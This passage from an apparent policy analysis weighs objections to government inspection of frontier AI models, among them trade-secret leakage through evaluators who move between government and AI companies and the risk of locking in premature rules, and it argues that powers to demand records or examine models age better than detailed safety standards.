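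The second objection, that inspectors learn secrets a competitor or foreign government could use, is hard to dismiss. The same White House order made the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and the July FRONTIER text called for secure handling of reports and procedures for redacting them. Such rules can protect documents, but they do less to protect what an evaluator remembers after changing jobs. The pool of experts is small. Since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either did anything wrong, but a government that wants skilled inspectors will hire from the companies it inspects and lose staff to them.

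A third group fears that early rules will lock in the wrong requirements. AEI argues for starting with mandatory transparency because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Erben and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for caution, admitting that they would probably have given different advice on compute thresholds a year earlier. They also had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with company employees.

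President Trump went further at the signing of the September accord, doubting that outsiders could inspect AI models at all. He told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex.

These objections apply more strongly to some powers than to others. A detailed safety standard could well be out of date before it took effect. A power to demand records or examine a model is less likely to become outdated, because it does not prescribe how to build a model. It would also give legislators better evidence than Erben and colleagues had. The danger to trade secrets, however, is greatest with a general power to examine a model.
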